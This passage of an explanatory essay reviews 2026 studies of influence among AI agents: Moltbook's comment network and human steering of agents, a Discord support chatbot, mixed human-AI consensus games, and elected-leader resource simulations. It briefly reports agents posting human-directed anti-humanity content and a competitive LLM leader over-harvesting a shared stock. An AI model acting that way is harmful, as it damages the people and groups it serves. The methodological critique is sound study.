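One of its own results is a reason for caution. An agent's betweenness had a correlation of 0.875 with the number of agents it commented on, but only 0.41 with the number that commented on it. An agent could apparently become a go-between largely by writing many comments, whether or not they had any effect. In a town, a contact usually takes some of both people's time, so a leader with many contacts must at least seem worth talking to, whereas a contact on Moltbook takes almost no effort.

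*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports an extreme case in which four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those in the main sample, nearly all on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person probably controlled all four accounts.

Li's own map of Moltbook has almost the same number of agents, 22,620, but only 68,207 ties, of which 1.09% are mutual. This is partly because Li counted comments on posts but not replies to comments, where one would expect back-and-forth conversation. The sample of comments was also incomplete. Two maps of the same website can therefore differ by a factor of 12 on how often agents respond to each other.

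### Who was steering the agents

If people were telling the agents what to write, a map of the agents would partly show their owners' influence. Li tried to measure this from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at a steady rhythm, and that a person's prompts would disturb it. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5.

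Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were influenced by people, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of agents had posted too little to classify. By contrast, *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steered only 15–20% of the active posters in its data.

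Li used a shutdown to validate the timing measure. After a security breach, the site went offline for 44 hours by Li's count, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But no agent could return without a person's help, so the agents of attentive owners would have come back first even if those owners never told them what to write. Li also reports that the share of regular posters rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li's explanation is that these agents needed no manual work and resumed before the human operators did, which contradicts the earlier account that owners had to log their agents in again.

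The shutdown also served as a rough removal test. Posts hostile to humanity, which had made headlines, fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, and Li infers that people had been prompting agents to write them. That is plausible, but the phrase "my human" also became about a quarter as common, which Li attributes to a disruption of the topics the site suggested to agents. Because a shutdown changes many things at once, a fall in one kind of post doesn't show which change caused it. In the grant example, the city avoids this problem by changing only one thing, in cases chosen at random.

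Even a perfect measure of timing would miss much of how owners steer their agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, with some leaving it far more latitude than others. The users interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) mostly influenced their agents through source material, general direction and limits, and seldom controlled individual posts. One user's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". An agent can post exactly every four hours and still promote whatever its owner chose, much as a firm's representative at a hearing carries out the directors' policy.

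One owner can also have many agents. Security researchers at the company Wiz, whom Li cites, found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. A researcher who treats each agent as a separate actor could mistake a single owner's agents for a coalition.

### Whether agents changed what others wrote

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for influence on Moltbook separately from position. Each time an agent commented on a post, Li and colleagues compared the agent's own posts before and after the comment, for example 20 on each side. If the post had influenced the agent, the agent's later posts should have been more like it in meaning or wording than the earlier ones. On average they were not. The result looked much the same for posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Agents also didn't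 move towards the kinds of post that had earned them the most votes. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

They also calculated PageRank for each day and found that the top-ranked agents kept changing. Then they tried a method close to the one Hunter used in Atlanta, posting questions that asked which users were influential and reading the comments. The agents reached no consensus, and some of their answers referred to things that didn't exist.

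This is the most informative of the Moltbook studies on influence, because it measures position, reputation and effect, each in a different way. But its test of effect only looks for changes in what agents write about, so it would miss an agent that read a post, installed the tool it recommended, and went on writing about the same subjects. Only agents with many posts can have a long record before and after a comment, and the team found that the most active agents changed least anyway. The average effect could also be near zero even if a few agents do change others. To link position with effect, a researcher could compare comments on central agents' posts with comments on everyone else's.

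### A chatbot at the centre of a help channel

*Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that includes both people and AI. Users of VRChat, a virtual-reality meeting place, get help in two channels on the chat service Discord. Users answer each other's questions in the first channel, and a chatbot called Kapa answers them in the second. The researchers collected 81,784 messages from the first channel and 28,261 from the second, from August 2023 to June 2024, and recorded a tie between each asker and whoever replied.

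The human channel contained many separate clusters, joined by a few busy helpers. The AI channel was close to a star with Kapa at the hub. Kapa wrote 19,920 of the channel's 25,356 replies, although it splits each answer into three messages, which inflates the count.

Kapa's central position was almost inevitable, because the channel exists for it to answer questions. Zhang and colleagues also measured the tone of messages, how closely replies matched the question and how many reactions they received. They didn't measure whether people followed the advice or whether it worked, so they have no measure of influence separate from centrality. By Emerson's reasoning, users may not depend much on Kapa, since they can ask people in the other channel. The operators could test this by switching Kapa off in randomly chosen weeks and counting how many questions moved to the human channel and how many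 went unanswered.

### Mixed groups agreeing on a description

In an experiment from September 2026, people and AI agents did not differ on a network measure but did differ on other measures. For *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 127 people from Chinese universities to play a 40-round game in groups of 24. In each round, players were paired at random. Both partners wrote one sentence about the same abstract figure, then saw each other's sentence and earned money according to how similar the two were. The groups contained 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 AI agents, and the people knew only that some of their partners might be AI.

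Agreement at the end was higher with three agents than with none, lower with eight or 12, and high again with 18. But the groups agreed on different descriptions, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in the human-led ones and "triangle" and "square" in the agent-led ones.

Chen and colleagues built an influence network from changes in the descriptions. Software turned each sentence into a point, so sentences with similar meanings were close together. If B's sentence moved in the direction of A's previous one, A received credit for influencing B. For each pair in each round, the researchers kept only the stronger direction, then averaged the credits and calculated PageRank. The scores of people and agents did not differ significantly in any group, though a few agents in the groups with 12 and 18 scored far above average.

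However, in every group with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' opening descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's, which suggests that the agents may still have had special influence. Participants also tended to see more AI leadership in groups with more agents, although this trend fell just short of statistical significance.

One reason for the mismatch is that the network scores compare individuals. If 18 agents and six people have the same average score, the agents still hold three quarters of the total. The agents were also far more alike than the people before the game began, because they were copies of one model. Two Altneustadt shopkeepers might act alike because they dealt with the same bank and councillors, but copies of a model can act alike without any ties. A person who drifts towards one agent drifts towards all 18, so each agent gets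 only a small share of the credit, and a researcher who looks only for well-placed individuals will miss their combined influence.

The score also seems poorly suited to the game. It credits A when B's new sentence moves towards what A wrote in the previous round. But B writes before seeing A's sentence, and A's previous sentence usually went to someone else. Unless the two had met earlier, the movement can't be a response to A. On average, two players met fewer than twice in 40 rounds, so the ties are weak evidence in any case.

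Chen and colleagues also report that agents contributed 60.7% of the final vocabulary when they were a third of the group. This is less striking than it sounds, because their formula already adjusts for the agents' share of the players, so a contribution in proportion to their numbers would score 50%, not 33%.

The study's best evidence comes from changing the agents. In groups with eight agents, the researchers told some to stick to their own wording and others to imitate their partners. With stubborn agents, agreement fell by 9.6%, and the agents' contribution to the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their contribution to the words, more than doubled. With imitative agents, this ratio fell by 43%. When a weaker model replaced the original one, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, higher than in the group with no agents. These comparisons measure influence separately from the network.

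However, each version of the experiment appears, from the numbers of participants, to have had only one group. The 24 players in a group all affect each other, so they aren't 24 independent cases. One group might settle on a rabbit because an early player happened to think of it. Separating the agents' effect from such accidents would require several groups of each kind.

### Elected leaders among language models

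Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, ran 640 simulations in which eight or 20 AI agents shared a stock of resources, like fishers on a lake. If they took too much, the stock ran out and the simulation ended. Some groups had no leader, some had a fixed one, and some elected one in each of up to six cycles. The four candidates' personalities ranged from altruistic to competitive. The winner's policy then guided the group. The leader also saw how much each agent had actually taken and reported on it to the others.

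Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader. Because the researchers varied leadership themselves, this is separate evidence of its effect. But the groups also differed in membership. Those without a leader consisted entirely of neutral voters, while those with elections also included four candidates with personalities, and an altruistic candidate takes little whether or not it wins.

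Faulkner and colleagues also mapped the discussions, drawing a tie whenever one agent mentioned another or chose it to speak next. Voters mostly preferred altruistic and cooperative candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. But mentions and nominations to speak did not match the votes. In balanced groups, cooperative candidates received 82.6 of these on average and competitive ones 63.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. In groups that leaned towards competitive candidates, losing candidates who were self-interested scored higher than cooperative candidates on a measure that gives more weight to attention from prominent agents.

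The researchers call this the "Losing Voice" effect and describe the losers as influential outsiders, inferring their influence from centrality. But an agent that takes too much may attract many mentions because the others are complaining about it. With only ten runs of each setting, a real difference between winners and losers could also easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The groups with fixed leaders allow a better comparison because different leaders held the same position. In eight-agent groups running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and instructed to be truthful, the stock lasted an average of 5.8 cycles under a cooperative leader and 1.1 under a competitive one. But the competitive leader took about 35 units per cycle for itself from a stock that holds 100 when full, so it could have done much of the damage without persuading anyone. To measure its influence on the other agents, the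 researchers could let it set the policy but not take a share.
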